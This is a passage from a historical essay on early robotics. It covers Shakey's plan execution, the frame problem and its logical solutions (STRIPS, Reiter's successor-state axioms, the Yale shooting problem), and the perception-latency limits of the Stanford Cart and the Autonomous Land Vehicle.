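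The team wrote the intermediate-level actions as condition-action tables. Each line has a condition, one or more actions, and the label of the line to try next. The program goes down the table until it finds a true condition, runs the actions on that line, and usually returns to the top, where it tests whether the job is finished. The lowest-level pushing routine checks these things in order:

1. Has the box reached its target?
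2. Does the model have the box's position accurately enough to continue?
3. Has the box gone past the target?
4. Has the robot pushed the box into a wall?
5. Is the robot in proper contact with the box?

PLANEX treated the whole plan in much the same way, since it also checked the goal first and worked backwards.

A table like this could run forever if an action kept failing, so the program counted how many times it had used each line. By default, it would run a line's actions up to three times. If that line's condition was true a fourth time, the program stopped and returned to the routine that had called it. It did not report what had gone wrong, so the calling routine had to test for the intended result.

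The lowest level had three built-in reactions. The robot ended a roll early if it touched something, lost contact with a box it was pushing, or pushed against something that would not move. In the last case it also backed away six inches, and a program could not override this reaction.

Every movement increased the model's estimate of the robot's position error. Before relying on the position, a routine compared this estimate with the error it could tolerate, often one or two feet. If the estimate was too large, the routine took a new picture of a landmark and reset the estimate.

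This worked well for slipping wheels, but it did not help with moved boxes. The starting model gave each box's position to within 0.1 feet, and that error estimate did not grow over time. If somebody moved a box to the far side of the room, the model would still have the old position with the same small error.

### The box in the doorway

The BOX2 task was meant to test how Shakey recovered from a surprise. After the robot gets through the first door and is about to cross the mystery room, an experimenter puts a box in front of DMYSCLK, the door to the clock room.

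Because the model lists the contents of the mystery room as unknown, the GOTO2 routine takes a picture to check that the path is clear. It finds an object in the way. Another vision routine measures the object, names it BOX3 and enters it in the model as blocking the door. GOTO2 can't continue, so PLANEX takes over.

The rest of the original plan no longer works, because DMYSCLK is the only door between the mystery room and the clock room. But the plan's general pattern still works if the robot starts again from the mystery room and uses different doors. The robot can go to DMYSPDP and through it into the computer room, go to DPDPCLK and through it into the clock room, and then block DPDPCLK. PLANEX finds this version without STRIPS. In the clock room, the robot pushes BOX2 around BOX1 and up to the door.

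In a second task, the robot must unblock the door DMYSCLK from the mystery room. STRIPS reuses the first four steps of the stored pattern, which take the robot from any room through a second into a third, and adds an UNBLOCK step to push BOX3 away.

Raphael and colleagues' account, written in December 1971, describes planned experiments and their expected results. Nilsson, who reprinted it in 1984, added that the team later carried out the experiments and filmed them. The best evidence from the time is the project's next annual report, from December 1972, in which Hart and colleagues describe a filmed run. The robot was heading through a second room into a third when it found a box blocking the doorway. PLANEX chose a different version of the plan and sent the robot through a fourth room. The 1972 report does not name the boxes, but the route matches the BOX3 episode.

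So Shakey did recover from a blocked doorway at least once. How reliably it could do this is unknown, because none of these accounts gives the number of attempts or a success rate. There cannot have been many attempts, since Kuipers and colleagues estimate that Shakey probably travelled less than a kilometre in its whole working life. The BOX2 task with its detour took roughly 60 feet, going by the coordinates in the model, so a kilometre would be enough for only about fifty runs, even if the robot had done nothing else.

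### What the checks missed

PLANEX tested its kernels by trying to prove them from the model. Fikes and Nilsson acknowledge that it took the sensor reports as given. If a statement in a kernel came out false, PLANEX did not allow for sensor error, and if it couldn't determine whether a statement was true, it did not request another picture.

The BOX3 episode also depended on an entry in the model indicating that the mystery room might contain something new. In a room with known contents, the robot did not check its path with the camera. If it bumped into something there, it assumed that it had its own position wrong, not the furniture's, and took a picture of a landmark to correct it. This would not have added an unexpected box to the model, so the robot could have set off on the same route and hit the box again.

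After the vision routine found BOX3, it assumed that the box was pushable, an assumption the report calls "perhaps optimistic". This mattered for the second task because the UNBLOCK operator required a pushable box. If BOX3 had been too heavy, the robot would have pushed, met resistance and backed away. But STRIPS had no operator that could change whether a box was pushable, so unless some other routine corrected the model's entry for BOX3, the model would still have supported the same plan.

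Changes unrelated to the current task went unnoticed. This was partly deliberate, since a robot that reconsidered its plan whenever anything moved would get little done. The approach worked because very little moved. Brooks writes that Shakey's experiments included a "gremlin", a person who secretly moved a block while the robot was working, usually about once in a run of many hours. The robot did not see the block move, but it might later notice a change that directly affected its task.

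The SRI team described the conditions similarly. Raphael wrote in 1972 that the robot had so far been the only active element in a static environment. Hart and colleagues wanted a new planning system that could work among people who were also changing things, produce plans with branches, and include steps for gathering information. STRIPS could produce only a fixed sequence of actions, so it could not plan to look through a doorway first and then decide which way to go.

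## Keeping the model true after an action: the frame problem

When Shakey went through a door, a few of the 170 or so statements in its model became false and the rest stayed true. A person can easily tell which ones changed, but a program that reasons in formal logic needs a way to work this out. The frame problem, in its original sense, is how to do so without listing everything that each action leaves unchanged. Philosophers later extended the name to the broader problem of how any reasoner finds the relevant facts without checking all the irrelevant ones.

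The frame problem was mostly not why robots of Shakey's time failed, though the philosopher Daniel Dennett writes in *Cognitive Wheels* that critics of AI were tempted to name it as the field's cause of death. The SRI team avoided the logical problem in 1970 with a simple convention, and logicians have since largely solved it. The larger problem is harder, but no classical robot worked in a setting varied enough to run into it.

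### Writing about change in logic

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem in 1969, using the situation calculus, McCarthy's method for writing about change in ordinary logic. A situation is the state of the whole world at one moment. Every statement whose truth can change includes the situation in which it holds, so INROOM(BOX1, ROOM2, S0) means that BOX1 is in ROOM2 in the starting situation, S0. The situation that results from doing action a in situation s is written do(a, s).

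Take a robot in ROOM1, a box in ROOM2 and an open door between them. An *effect axiom* gives the result of going through the door:

INROOM(ROBOT, ROOM1, s) ∧ DOORSTATUS(DOOR1, OPEN, s) → INROOM(ROBOT, ROOM2, do(GOTHRU(DOOR1, ROOM1, ROOM2), s))

In words, if the robot is in ROOM1 and the door is open, then after going through the door the robot is in ROOM2.

Suppose the robot has gone through to fetch the box. Its next steps will work only if the box is still in ROOM2. The box was there in S0, but the robot is now in a new situation, and the effect axiom doesn't rule out that the box moved or vanished as the robot came through the door. No rule of logic carries the old fact forward. The programmer has to add a *frame axiom*:

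INROOM(BOX1, r, s) → INROOM(BOX1, r, do(GOTHRU(DOOR1, ROOM1, ROOM2), s))

This means that BOX1 stays in whatever room it was in when the robot goes through the door. Without a similar axiom for the door, the robot can't infer that it will be able to get back out.

*Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus* (Schubert, 1990) retells the example in which McCarthy and Hayes came across the difficulty. They wanted to prove that a person could start a conversation by looking up a telephone number and dialling it. They wrote plausible axioms for both actions, but the proof failed because nothing guaranteed that the caller would still have a telephone after looking up the number. They added the missing guarantees by hand and pointed out how many a longer plan would need. With A actions and F kinds of changeable fact, there could be up to A × F guarantees.

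### Counting Shakey's frame axioms

SRI's list for the 1971 experiments has eight operators, which together change six predicates. The table shows which predicates each operator's add and delete lists affect.

| Operator | AT | NEXTTO | INROOM | THETA (heading) | BLOCKED | UNBLOCKED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOTO2 (go to a door or object) | yes | yes | | | | |
| NAVTO (go to a point) | yes | yes | | | | |
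| GOTHRUDR (go through a door) | yes | yes | yes | | | |
| POINT (turn to face a direction) | | | | yes | | |
| PUSH (push an object to a point) | yes | yes | | | | |
| PUSH3 (push an object to a door or another object) | yes | yes | | | | |
| BLOCK (block a door) | yes | yes | | | yes | yes |
| UNBLOCK (clear a door) | yes | yes | | | yes | yes |

Eight operators and six predicates make 48 combinations, and 47 of them would need a frame axiom in the situation calculus. All 28 blanks would need one. So would all but one of the marked combinations, because an operator usually changes a predicate for some things and not for others. PUSH, for example, changes the position of the robot and one box but leaves the other boxes where they are. The exception is the combination of POINT and THETA, which would need no frame axiom because only the robot has a heading.

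A patient programmer could write 47 axioms in an afternoon. Dennett similarly writes that the early Shakey could consider all its frame axioms because its world was so simple and sterile. The problem is how quickly the number of combinations of actions and kinds of fact grows. Adding an operator for opening doors and a predicate for whether a door is open would raise it from 48 to 63. A household robot with 200 actions and 1,000 kinds of changeable fact would have 200,000 combinations.

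Reasoning with the axioms would have taken more work than writing them. Cordell Green, a member of the SRI group, had built a planner that treated a planning problem as one theorem to prove. In Shakey's plan to block a door with BOX2, the last step requires BOX2 to be in the clock room. Green's method would have had to prove that this was still true after each of the four earlier steps, do the same for every other fact the plan relied on, and repeat the work for each alternative plan it tried. It also mixed the search for a good sequence of actions with the search for a proof about a single situation. Nilsson and Fikes judged the method grossly inefficient.

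### What STRIPS left alone

STRIPS used logic only to answer questions about one model at a time, and used the add and delete lists to produce the next model. Applying GOTHRUDR changes a handful of statements and leaves the other 160 or so untouched, so the work depends on how much the action changes rather than how much the robot knows. The AI researcher Drew McDermott later named this the "sleeping dog" strategy, after the advice to let sleeping dogs lie.

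The method depends on complete lists, and Shakey's had gaps. The table lists only POINT as changing the robot's heading. But the robot had to turn left by about 90 degrees to get through the first door in the BOX2 task, so after that step the planner's imagined model still had the old heading. This did little harm, because the low-level TURN routine recorded the real heading when the robot turned, and few goals depended on heading. If a goal had depended on it, PLANEX would have found the goal unmet at the end and requested a new plan.

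A gap in PUSH could have mattered more. PUSH can move a box to any point in a room, including right in front of a door, but its lists include neither BLOCKED nor UNBLOCKED. STRIPS could therefore plan to push a box in front of a door and then drive the robot through that door.

The SRI team had anticipated this sort of problem. Nilsson documents that they asked what a routine that moves the robot should have to update. It must change the robot's position in the model, but the model might also contain any number of statements that depended on the old position, and the programmer could not know them all in advance.

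To handle this, they divided the predicates into two classes. Action routines had to update only simple statements that used "primitive" predicates, such as AT. The system stored every other statement with a list of the primitive statements it was derived from. When a program requested a derived statement, the system first checked that all the statements on its list were still in the model. If any were missing, the system discarded the derived statement.

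For example, NEXTTO(BOX1, BOX2) might depend on the recorded positions of the two boxes. If the robot pushes BOX1 away, the pushing routine replaces BOX1's position and leaves NEXTTO unchanged. When a program next checks whether the boxes are next to each other, the system finds that a supporting statement is missing and drops the old answer. The SRI team could therefore add new predicates without rewriting the action routines, and the robot worked out derived statements only when it needed them.

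This rule removes conclusions that have lost their support, but it does not add new ones. If the push leaves BOX1 beside a third box, a program still has to work that out. The rule also works poorly for statements that depend on an absence. A door is unblocked because no box is in front of it. When the robot pushes a box there, the model loses the statement of the box's old position, perhaps in a far corner. No one would have thought to list that position as a reason for calling the door clear, so the rule leaves the door marked as unblocked. By 1971 the team was handling blocked doors and NEXTTO by naming them directly in the operators' lists, and the gap in PUSH shows how easily a person writing such lists can miss an entry.

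### Default reasoning and the Yale shooting

STRIPS worked, but its central assumption, that things stay as they are unless something changes them, was a programming convention. Logicians wanted to state the assumption inside logic so that they could prove when it was safe. This is hard to do in classical logic, which is monotonic, meaning that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Conclusions based on the STRIPS assumption sometimes have to be withdrawn when new information arrives. For example, if a program concludes that a box is still red after the robot moves it, it should withdraw that conclusion when it receives the information that the robot moved the box into a vat of blue paint.

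By 1980 several researchers had designed logics that could do this. *On Reasoning by Default* (Reiter, 1978) included a "frame default" in its survey of such reasoning. Roughly, it allows the conclusion that a fact still holds after an action if it held before and nothing known contradicts it. McCarthy's version, circumscription, treats every change as an abnormality and selects the accounts of events with the fewest abnormalities.

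Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested these logics on a tiny story that people now call the Yale shooting problem. Somebody loads a gun, waits a while, and fires at a person who is alive at the start. The axioms state that loading makes the gun loaded and that firing a loaded gun kills the target. Everything else should persist by default. Surely the person dies. But two histories fit the axioms equally well:

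| Step | Expected history | Unwanted history |
|---|---|---|
| Load | The gun becomes loaded. | The gun becomes loaded. |
| Wait | Nothing changes. | The gun becomes unloaded. |
| Shoot | The person dies. | Nothing changes. |

After the gun is loaded, each history contains exactly one exception to the rule that things stay the same. In the expected history, the shot kills the target. In the unwanted one, the gun becomes unloaded during the wait, so the shot has no effect and the target survives. A person rejects the unwanted history because nothing would have unloaded the gun. The logics compared histories only by their exceptions, so they favored neither and supported only the conclusion that one of the two had happened.

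The same thing can happen with a door. Suppose a robot clears a doorway, photographs a wall, and then drives through the doorway. In one history it ends up in the next room, but in the other the doorway becomes blocked for no reason during the photograph and the robot stays where it was. Hanks and McDermott found that the problem arose whichever of the logics they used and however they represented time, and they discussed two then-recent proposals for dealing with it.

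### Reiter's solution

A different approach lists, for each kind of fact, the actions that can change it. Schubert, building on work by Andrew Haas, gives the example of a robot holding an object. If the robot is no longer holding the object after an action, it must have put the object down or dropped it. Walking across the room is neither of those actions, so a robot that does this is still holding the object. The argument uses ordinary logic with no defaults, and the lists are short because few actions affect any given fact.

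Schubert's axiom also handles uncertainty well. Suppose a robot drops a cup, which will break if it is fragile. If the robot doesn't know whether the cup is fragile, it should leave open whether the cup broke. The default methods favor fewer changes, so a robot using them would conclude that the cup is intact and therefore not fragile. Schubert's axiom supports neither conclusion. But if the robot later finds the cup broken after a single action, it can use the axiom to infer that the action was dropping the cup.

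In 1991 Reiter published a general way to put the causes of change together in one formula, a *successor-state axiom*. For a changeable fact F, it reads:

F(do(a, s)) ⟺ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s))

Here γ⁺(a, s) stands for the conditions under which action a makes F true, and γ⁻(a, s) for those under which it makes F false. F is true after an action if and only if the action made it true, or it was already true and the action did not make it false. The "only if" half replaces the frame axioms.

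For the robot that has to fetch a box from the next room, let PUSHTHRU(BOX1, d, q, r) be the action of pushing BOX1 through door d from room q into room r. The box and the door then need one axiom each:

INROOM(BOX1, r, do(a, s)) ⟺ (∃d, q) a = PUSHTHRU(BOX1, d, q, r) ∨ [INROOM(BOX1, r, s) ∧ ¬(∃d, q) a = PUSHTHRU(BOX1, d, r, q)]

DOORSTATUS(DOOR1, OPEN, do(a, s)) ⟺ a = OPENDOOR(DOOR1) ∨ [DOORSTATUS(DOOR1, OPEN, s) ∧ a ≠ CLOSEDOOR(DOOR1)]

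The symbol ∃ means "there is some". Under the first axiom, BOX1 is in a room if the robot has just pushed it in, or if it was there before and the robot has not just pushed it out.

The plan has three steps, and a program can follow the facts through them:

1. The robot goes through DOOR1 into ROOM2. This is neither a push nor a closing, so BOX1 is still in ROOM2 and the door is still open.
2. The robot goes to BOX1. Again neither fact changes.
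3. The robot pushes BOX1 through DOOR1 into ROOM1. The first half of the box's axiom now applies, and BOX1 is in ROOM1.

The program also needs axioms stating that actions with different names are different actions, and an axiom for the preconditions of each action. For Shakey's operators, six successor-state axioms and eight precondition axioms would replace the 47 frame axioms and the separate effect axioms.

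The Yale shooting problem does not arise in this form, because waiting is not on the list of actions that unload a gun. The gun stays loaded, and the shot kills the person.

Reiter's formula saves more writing than reasoning. To find out where a box is after fifty actions, a program using it may still have to go through all fifty, while STRIPS only has to look the box up. The SRI team had adopted the sleeping-dog strategy for practical reasons, but Schubert showed that it is logically sound if the lists of possible causes are complete.

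In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Frame Problem*, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan considers the technical problem "more-or-less solved". He adds that a full solution must also handle simultaneous actions, uncertain outcomes, continuous change and indirect effects, and that several now do so well enough for logic-based AI.

### Three robots and a bomb

Dennett introduces the wider problem with a fable about three robots. The first, R1, has its spare battery in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. R1's memory includes the fact that the bomb is on the wagon too, but R1 does not infer that pulling the wagon will bring the bomb along.

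Logicians call this problem of side effects the ramification problem. The STRIPS convention runs into it because an operator's lists have to mention every effect. Dennett's example is carrying a plate with a turkey sandwich on it from the kitchen to another room. If the lists mention only the plate, the model leaves the turkey in the kitchen. A programmer can add a rule that things on a plate move with the plate, but then has to handle a plate that tips over or a cat that was sitting on it. *A Closed-Form Solution to the Ramification Problem (Sometimes)* (McIlraith, 1997) gives a solution for a restricted class of theories. It uses general constraints on what can be true together, which imply indirect effects without anyone listing them.

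R1's designers build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of an action before acting. Its bomb goes off just after it has proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The designers then build R2D1, which has a method for telling relevant implications from irrelevant ones. Its bomb also explodes, while R2D1 sits outside the room adding thousands of irrelevant implications to a list of things to ignore.

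R1D1 and R2D1 run out of time even though all their conclusions are correct, so better logic would not have saved them. Dennett quotes Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, on why adding axioms about relevance doesn't help. An axiom can only allow more conclusions, so the system still produces the unwanted ones, plus statements that they are irrelevant. Perfect information about probabilities would not help either. Even if R1D1 had stored the fact that the bomb has a 0.997 chance of staying on the wagon, it would still have to find that fact among all the others.

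Actions also have too many preconditions to list, which McCarthy called the qualification problem. He illustrated it with the puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a small boat. Somebody new to the puzzle might propose a bridge, since the puzzle doesn't rule one out, or object that the boat could leak. The puzzle could be reworded to rule out both, but there would always be other possibilities.

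Shakey's operator for going through a door had five preconditions, which did not include a charged battery, a working radio link or a dry floor. The SRI team left such conditions out and relied on checks during execution to catch some of the failures. This seems to work better than a longer list would have, because a robot that detects it has not moved can try something else without knowing why it is stuck.

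### Fodor and Dreyfus on relevance

The philosopher Jerry Fodor compared the frame problem to Hamlet's problem of when to stop thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a robot that takes a cup from a cupboard. The robot has to update the cup's location, and also the location of any spoon in the cup. Fodor's question is how the robot could ever determine that it had revised everything that needed revising. Until it has determined that, it cannot safely assume that the rest of the world is unchanged.

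To consider only the relevant effects of an action, a robot must first work out which ones are relevant, and that depends on its task. A robot making tea needs to know that the cup is now ready to fill, while one cleaning the cupboard needs to know that the shelf under the cup is now bare. Fodor argued that, as in science, any fact could turn out to bear on any other, so no one can decide in advance which facts to ignore. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, saw a regress in using the context to pick out the relevant features. The program would have to recognise the context by its own relevant features, and for that it would need a wider context.

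Fast search doesn't solve this problem. Shanahan points out that a web search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but somebody first has to think of combining the two.

McDermott replied that people miss consequences too, so a robot need only do about as well as they do. This lower standard is reasonable, because a robot doesn't need to foresee everything. Fodor answered that limiting how much a robot considers doesn't determine which facts it should consider.

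Fodor also attacked the assumption that most things stay the same. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. Switching off the fridge changes a fact about every particle in the universe. Robot builders face a practical version of this problem. Shakey's model recorded each box's position relative to the building, so these entries stayed the same when the robot moved. If the team had stored each box's distance from the robot instead, nearly every move would have changed every entry. The STRIPS convention worked partly because people had chosen predicates that suited it.

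Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, calls these philosophical objections "merely superficially related" to the original problem. The two are at least separable, since R2D1 could use a complete set of successor-state axioms to work out what follows from pulling the wagon, but would still need a way to choose which consequences to work out first. Fodor considered relevance a fundamental barrier to explaining thought as computation. Language models now pick out relevant facts in open-ended tasks, which counts against such a general claim, but they do not do it by applying rules to stored sentences, the method Dreyfus attacked.

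### Whether it stopped the robots

The logical frame problem did not stop Shakey, because STRIPS avoided it with almost no extra work. The planner struggled with long plans because there were so many possible action sequences. An action's lists could have caused trouble by omitting a side effect, such as a pushed box blocking a door, but with only seven rooms and a few boxes, the team could have fixed such gaps by adding entries.

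Reiter's axiom can give a wrong answer when something other than the robot changes the world. Suppose a person closes DOOR1 while the robot is looking at BOX1. The axiom implies that the door is still open, because the robot has not closed it. The deduction is valid, but it rests on the false assumption that nobody else is acting. A frame axiom would give the same wrong answer. Schubert notes that frame axioms are implausible in any world with several agents, since in real life nothing guarantees that one's possessions will stay put while one consults a phone book. Lecture slides by Brachman and Levesque (2005) list the absence of hidden outside actions as a limitation of the basic situation calculus.

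If the axioms included the person's actions, the robot could work out that the door is shut, but only if it knew that the person had shut it. It would have to see or hear that happen, or look at the door again. So a robot that shares its world with people needs more sensing, or at least a model that becomes less certain of a fact as time passes. Shakey did the latter for its own position but not for the boxes. Better axioms would also preserve any error that had already entered the model because a vision routine misread a picture or a wheel slipped.

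The relevance problem should cause a different pattern of failure from poor vision or slow computers. Even a robot with perfect sight should have trouble in an ordinary house. As its designers add more facts and more kinds of objects, it should either take longer over each decision, like R2D1, or act promptly and overlook important side effects, like R1. Better cameras would not help, and faster computers would help only until the designers added more facts.

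There is no record of a classical robot failing in this way. Shakey's model mostly described walls and doors that never moved, and the other robots of the period had no large stock of general knowledge to search either. Other difficulties stopped these robots long before their models held enough knowledge to make searching it a problem, so their history neither confirms nor refutes what Fodor and Dreyfus argued.

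The frame problem may have shaped the robots without ever appearing as a failure, because their designers had decided by hand most of what was relevant. The SRI team chose which predicates to include, which preconditions to check, and where it was worth looking for something new, marking only the mystery room's contents as unknown. In a building full of people, they would have had to mark every room's contents as unknown, and Shakey would have had to stop and take a picture before each move.

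## Slow perception in a changing world: the Stanford Cart and the Autonomous Land Vehicle

The Stanford Cart stopped to take pictures before every move. It then located the obstacles, planned a path, rolled about a metre and stopped again. Each cycle took 10 to 15 minutes. This worked fairly well indoors, but outdoors the shadows moved while the program was still processing the pictures. In the 1980s the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded the Autonomous Land Vehicle, which had to follow a road without stopping, so its engineers had to calculate how old a picture could be and still be safe to steer by.

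### The age of a plan

A sense-think-act robot always acts on old information. It can rely on a plan only if it finishes the last movement based on a picture before its surroundings change enough to spoil the plan. If they change sooner, a better planner doesn't help, and a slower one makes things worse by adding to the delay.

W may be days in a locked room but only a second or two in a busy corridor. A person could walk more than a kilometre during a 15-minute cycle. A touch switch like Shakey's avoids the delay by stopping the wheels without going through the model, but it works only on contact. The Cart didn't have a touch switch.

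### One metre with the Cart

Hans Moravec wrote the Cart's program at Stanford. The vehicle was about the size of a card table, a large computer controlled it by radio, and its only sensor was a television camera. Moravec (1983), in *The Stanford Cart and The CMU Rover*, describes the cycle:

1. The camera slides along a 52-centimetre track and takes nine pictures, 6.5 centimetres apart.
2. In the middle picture, the program looks for small patches that it located at the previous stop, and adds new ones. It prefers corners, because one part of a blank wall or a straight edge looks much like another.
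3. It finds the same patches in the other eight pictures, searching a blurred, shrunken copy of each picture first and then sharper ones.
4. It calculates how far away each patch is from how much it shifts between pictures. Nearby things shift more.
5. It compares the patches with their positions at the previous stop. The distance between two fixed points should not have changed, so it discards patches that disagree with the rest, usually keeping 10 to 20. From the apparent shift of these, it calculates how the Cart has moved.
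6. It enters the patches in the world model, treats them as circles on the floor and plans a short path around them, like a string pulled tight between pegs.
7. It runs the motors for the first 75 centimetres of the path, and the Cart stops again.

The distance measurements were reliable. According to *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World by a Seeing Robot* (Moravec, 1980), the pictures were about 256 points wide and the lens covered 60 degrees. An object 10 metres away therefore shifted by 11 or 12 points between pictures taken at opposite ends of the track, and an error of one point changed the estimate by nearly a metre. Between neighbouring camera positions, the object shifted by less than two points. The program combined the estimates from all 36 pairs of pictures, treating widely spaced pairs as more precise. Correct matches gave similar distances while wrong ones were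 scattered, so two or three correct matches out of eight were usually enough to find the right distance.

Estimating the Cart's own movement was less reliable, because the program matched only one picture from each stop. The program needed this estimate because the Cart could not measure how far its wheels had turned. It could only run the motors for a calculated time, which was accurate only to about 20 per cent even in good conditions.

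The 15 minutes fell into three roughly equal parts. The program spent the first five getting usable pictures. The equipment that converted them to numbers often lost lines, so the program took 30 raw pictures for every good one, or 270 at each stop. It spent the next five minutes finding and matching patches, and the last five on the world model, path planning and diagrams of the run. Moravec doesn't give a separate time for planning, so his figures neither confirm nor contradict Brooks's remark that these robots spent relatively little time on it.

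### Indoors and outdoors

The Cart completed several 20-metre indoor courses, each taking about five hours and requiring three or four swerves. Moravec filmed two long indoor runs and called them nearly perfect. In one, the Cart went around a chair, a cardboard icosahedron (a 20-sided solid) and a cardboard tree, then reached a cluttered wall and could not find a way past it. In the other, it was lining up with a narrow gap when Moravec had to stop the run because the battery was low and the computer was getting busier.

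Two other indoor attempts failed because the program never detected a cardboard tree, though it never missed a chair. Up close, the smooth white cardboard had almost no patches distinctive enough to track. When Moravec put a chair just in front of the tree, the run succeeded. The Cart's vision needed detail where Shakey's had needed plain surfaces, so a room that was easy for one robot could be hard for the other.

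On the outdoor run, the program first detected a chair straight ahead and steered around it, but after almost every move it underestimated how far the Cart had gone. When it detected the same distant obstacles again, it added them to its model in different places, until the model showed a clear path as blocked. Moravec restarted the program to empty the model. By then the Cart was four metres from a cardboard icosahedron, which the program failed to detect, and the Cart drove into it. Moravec moved the icosahedron aside and let the run continue, and the Cart later narrowly avoided a cardboard tree. Moravec counted two obstacles avoided and one hit.

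In sunlight, when the bright white icosahedron filled a tenth of the view, the camera automatically reduced its sensitivity and the background turned almost black. Shadows also moved by up to half a metre between the Cart's moves, and the program tended to track their sharp edges. It treated everything it tracked as stationary, so it registered a moving shadow as movement of the Cart. Its check on the distances between patches could miss this error because points along the edge of one shadow move together.

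With a one-second cycle, the shadows would have moved less than a millimetre between pictures. But Moravec's later tests suggest that slowness was not the main problem. The program already had a rough prediction of each move from its motor commands, but did not use it when deciding which patches to discard. Moravec added the prediction to that step and reran the program on the pictures from the outdoor run. Almost all the position errors disappeared, even though the pictures contained the same shadow movement.

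The collision had a similar cause. The program had correctly located a few points on the icosahedron, then discarded them because it could not match them between stops. Moravec concluded that planning around such points anyway would have prevented the worst failures. In his account, moving shadows were only one of several causes of the Cart's failures, though Brooks attributes the failures to them.

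### Driving without stopping

DARPA's Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV) was an eight-wheeled machine that carried its own computers. The contractor Martin Marietta had to have it follow a kilometre of paved road at 5 km/h by May 1985. For a moving vehicle, a picture goes out of date even if nothing else moves, because the vehicle soon reaches the end of the road that the picture shows clearly. Lowrie, Thomas and colleagues (1985), in *The Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV) Preliminary Road-Following Demonstration*, expressed the limit as an inequality:

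speed × 2T < L

T is the time the program needs to process one picture, and L is the length of the path it plans from that picture. The 2 is there because the vehicle moves for time T while the program processes the picture, and for another T while it processes the next one.

L could not exceed 10 metres, because errors grew with distance. The team expected the vehicle to stray by 0.3 metres plus 2 centimetres for every metre of path, and wanted it to stay within half a metre of the centre line. At 5 km/h, or 1.4 metres a second, T therefore had to be under 3.6 seconds. The program took 2.4 seconds.

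A separate steering program corrected the vehicle's course every 40 milliseconds, or 60 times for each new description of the road. It used the navigation system, not the camera, to keep the vehicle on the path already planned, so these frequent corrections did not make the path itself more up to date.

*Video Road-Following for the Autonomous Land Vehicle* (Turk, Morgenthaler and colleagues, 1987) reports the ALV's road runs of 1986. Carnegie Mellon University had its own vehicle, a converted van called the Navlab. *1986 Year End Report for Road Following at Carnegie Mellon* (Thorpe and Kanade, 1987) describes the Navlab driving along a narrow, winding park path. The 1985 and 1987 results in the table come from the National Academies' *Historical Perspective*, which dates the 20 km/h runs to 1987.

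| Date | Vehicle | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 1985 | ALV | 1 km of road at an average of 3 km/h |
| June 1986 | ALV | 4.5 km of road at up to 10 km/h |
| October 1986 | ALV | Up to 20 km/h on a clear stretch of road |
| Late 1986 | Navlab | Park path at 10 centimetres a second (0.36 km/h) |
| From August 1987 | ALV | Several kilometres across country at 3.5 to 5 km/h, completing about 75% of runs |

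By the time of the 20 km/h runs, the ALV's program took just over 2 seconds per picture, so the inequality requires a path of about 22 metres. If the 1985 error figures still applied, the vehicle could stray by about 0.75 metres. This was tolerable because a 3-metre vehicle on a 6-metre road has 1.5 metres to spare on each side. But the vehicle also had to detect the road further ahead. Turk and colleagues wanted longer road descriptions as well as faster ones, to leave room for an emergency stop.

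The inequality doesn't allow for anything moving onto the road. A simple obstacle check on the Navlab took about 5 seconds, during which the van moved half a metre. At the ALV's top speed, a vehicle would travel 28 metres in that time. The Navlab team ended every planned path with a stop, so that if the next path was late, the van would halt before reaching unchecked ground.

### The three-dimensional road

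Brooks presents the ALV as a defeat for the sense-think-act design. He says that the first attempts to build a three-dimensional model of the road failed, and that Martin Marietta and Carnegie Mellon then succeeded without such a model, by finding the road in the image and steering to stay on it. Brooks was promoting a rival design, and the teams' own papers support only part of his account.

Martin Marietta's 1985 program used a three-dimensional method based on research at the University of Maryland. It divided the two edges of the road into short paired segments and assumed that the segments in each pair were parallel in reality. In a picture, parallel lines seem to meet at a vanishing point, which the program used to calculate the slope of that stretch of road. But a pothole could make one edge jagged, so that a pair of segments spread apart with distance and the vanishing point fell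 below them. The program then calculated a road that folded back over the top of the vehicle.

So Brooks is right that such programs could produce "ludicrously wrong results". But Lowrie and colleagues caught this error by testing whether each point on the road was farther away than the last. They report that the 1985 demonstration succeeded, although the rules let the vehicle follow a surveyed map for up to a quarter of the distance when its vision program could not find the road.

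The team soon switched to assuming that the road was flat, which was much faster and accurate enough for the test track. The program found the road by colour, typically by subtracting the blue image from the red one, because the asphalt was bluish and the dirt beside it reddish. It then calculated where up to ten points on each edge of the road lay on the flat ground, much as Shakey's vision program had done with the corners of a box.

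Contrary to Brooks's account, the program sent these points as three-dimensional positions to another program, which used them to plan a path. *VITS* (Turk, Morgenthaler and colleagues, 1988), the paper Brooks cites on this system, also describes it as building symbolic descriptions of the road and of obstacles.

Carnegie Mellon's road finder was closer to what Brooks describes. It searched for the road directly in the picture and described it with just two numbers, the road's direction and its distance from the vehicle. But the Navlab also had a path planner, a central database of positions, and a laser rangefinder for locating obstacles in three dimensions.

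Both teams gave up trying to recover the road's full shape from a single picture. Thorpe and Kanade explain that a road that rises can look the same as one that gets wider. A program that allows for both can turn a few misclassified points into an imaginary hill or bend, while one that assumes a flat, straight road of fixed width will only get the position slightly wrong. Martin Marietta later tried to estimate hills again by assuming a constant width, but found that if the program outlined the road slightly too wide, the road appeared to go uphill, an error that a faster computer would not have fixed.

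### What faster computers could cure

Robot road speeds rose about ten-thousandfold between 1980 and 1989, from metres per hour to tens of kilometres per hour. The National Academies link this to the growth in computing power. But by their figures, computers became only about 200 times faster, from half a million instructions a second for the Cart to about 100 million at the end of the ALV project. An easier task probably accounts for part of the remaining factor of 50, since a road follower needs to find only the road, while Moravec's program had to locate obstacles.

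Two projects shortened the sense-think-act cycle by extracting less from each picture. In 1971, before Moravec's work on the Cart, Rod Schmidt programmed it to follow a white line at a slow walking pace without stopping. The program used only about a tenth of each picture, and it lost the line after about 15 metres. In the late 1980s, a team at the Bundeswehr University in Munich reached 100 km/h on the autobahn with simple detectors for road edges and other features. Their system had no obstacle detection, and shadows or puddles could cause errors.

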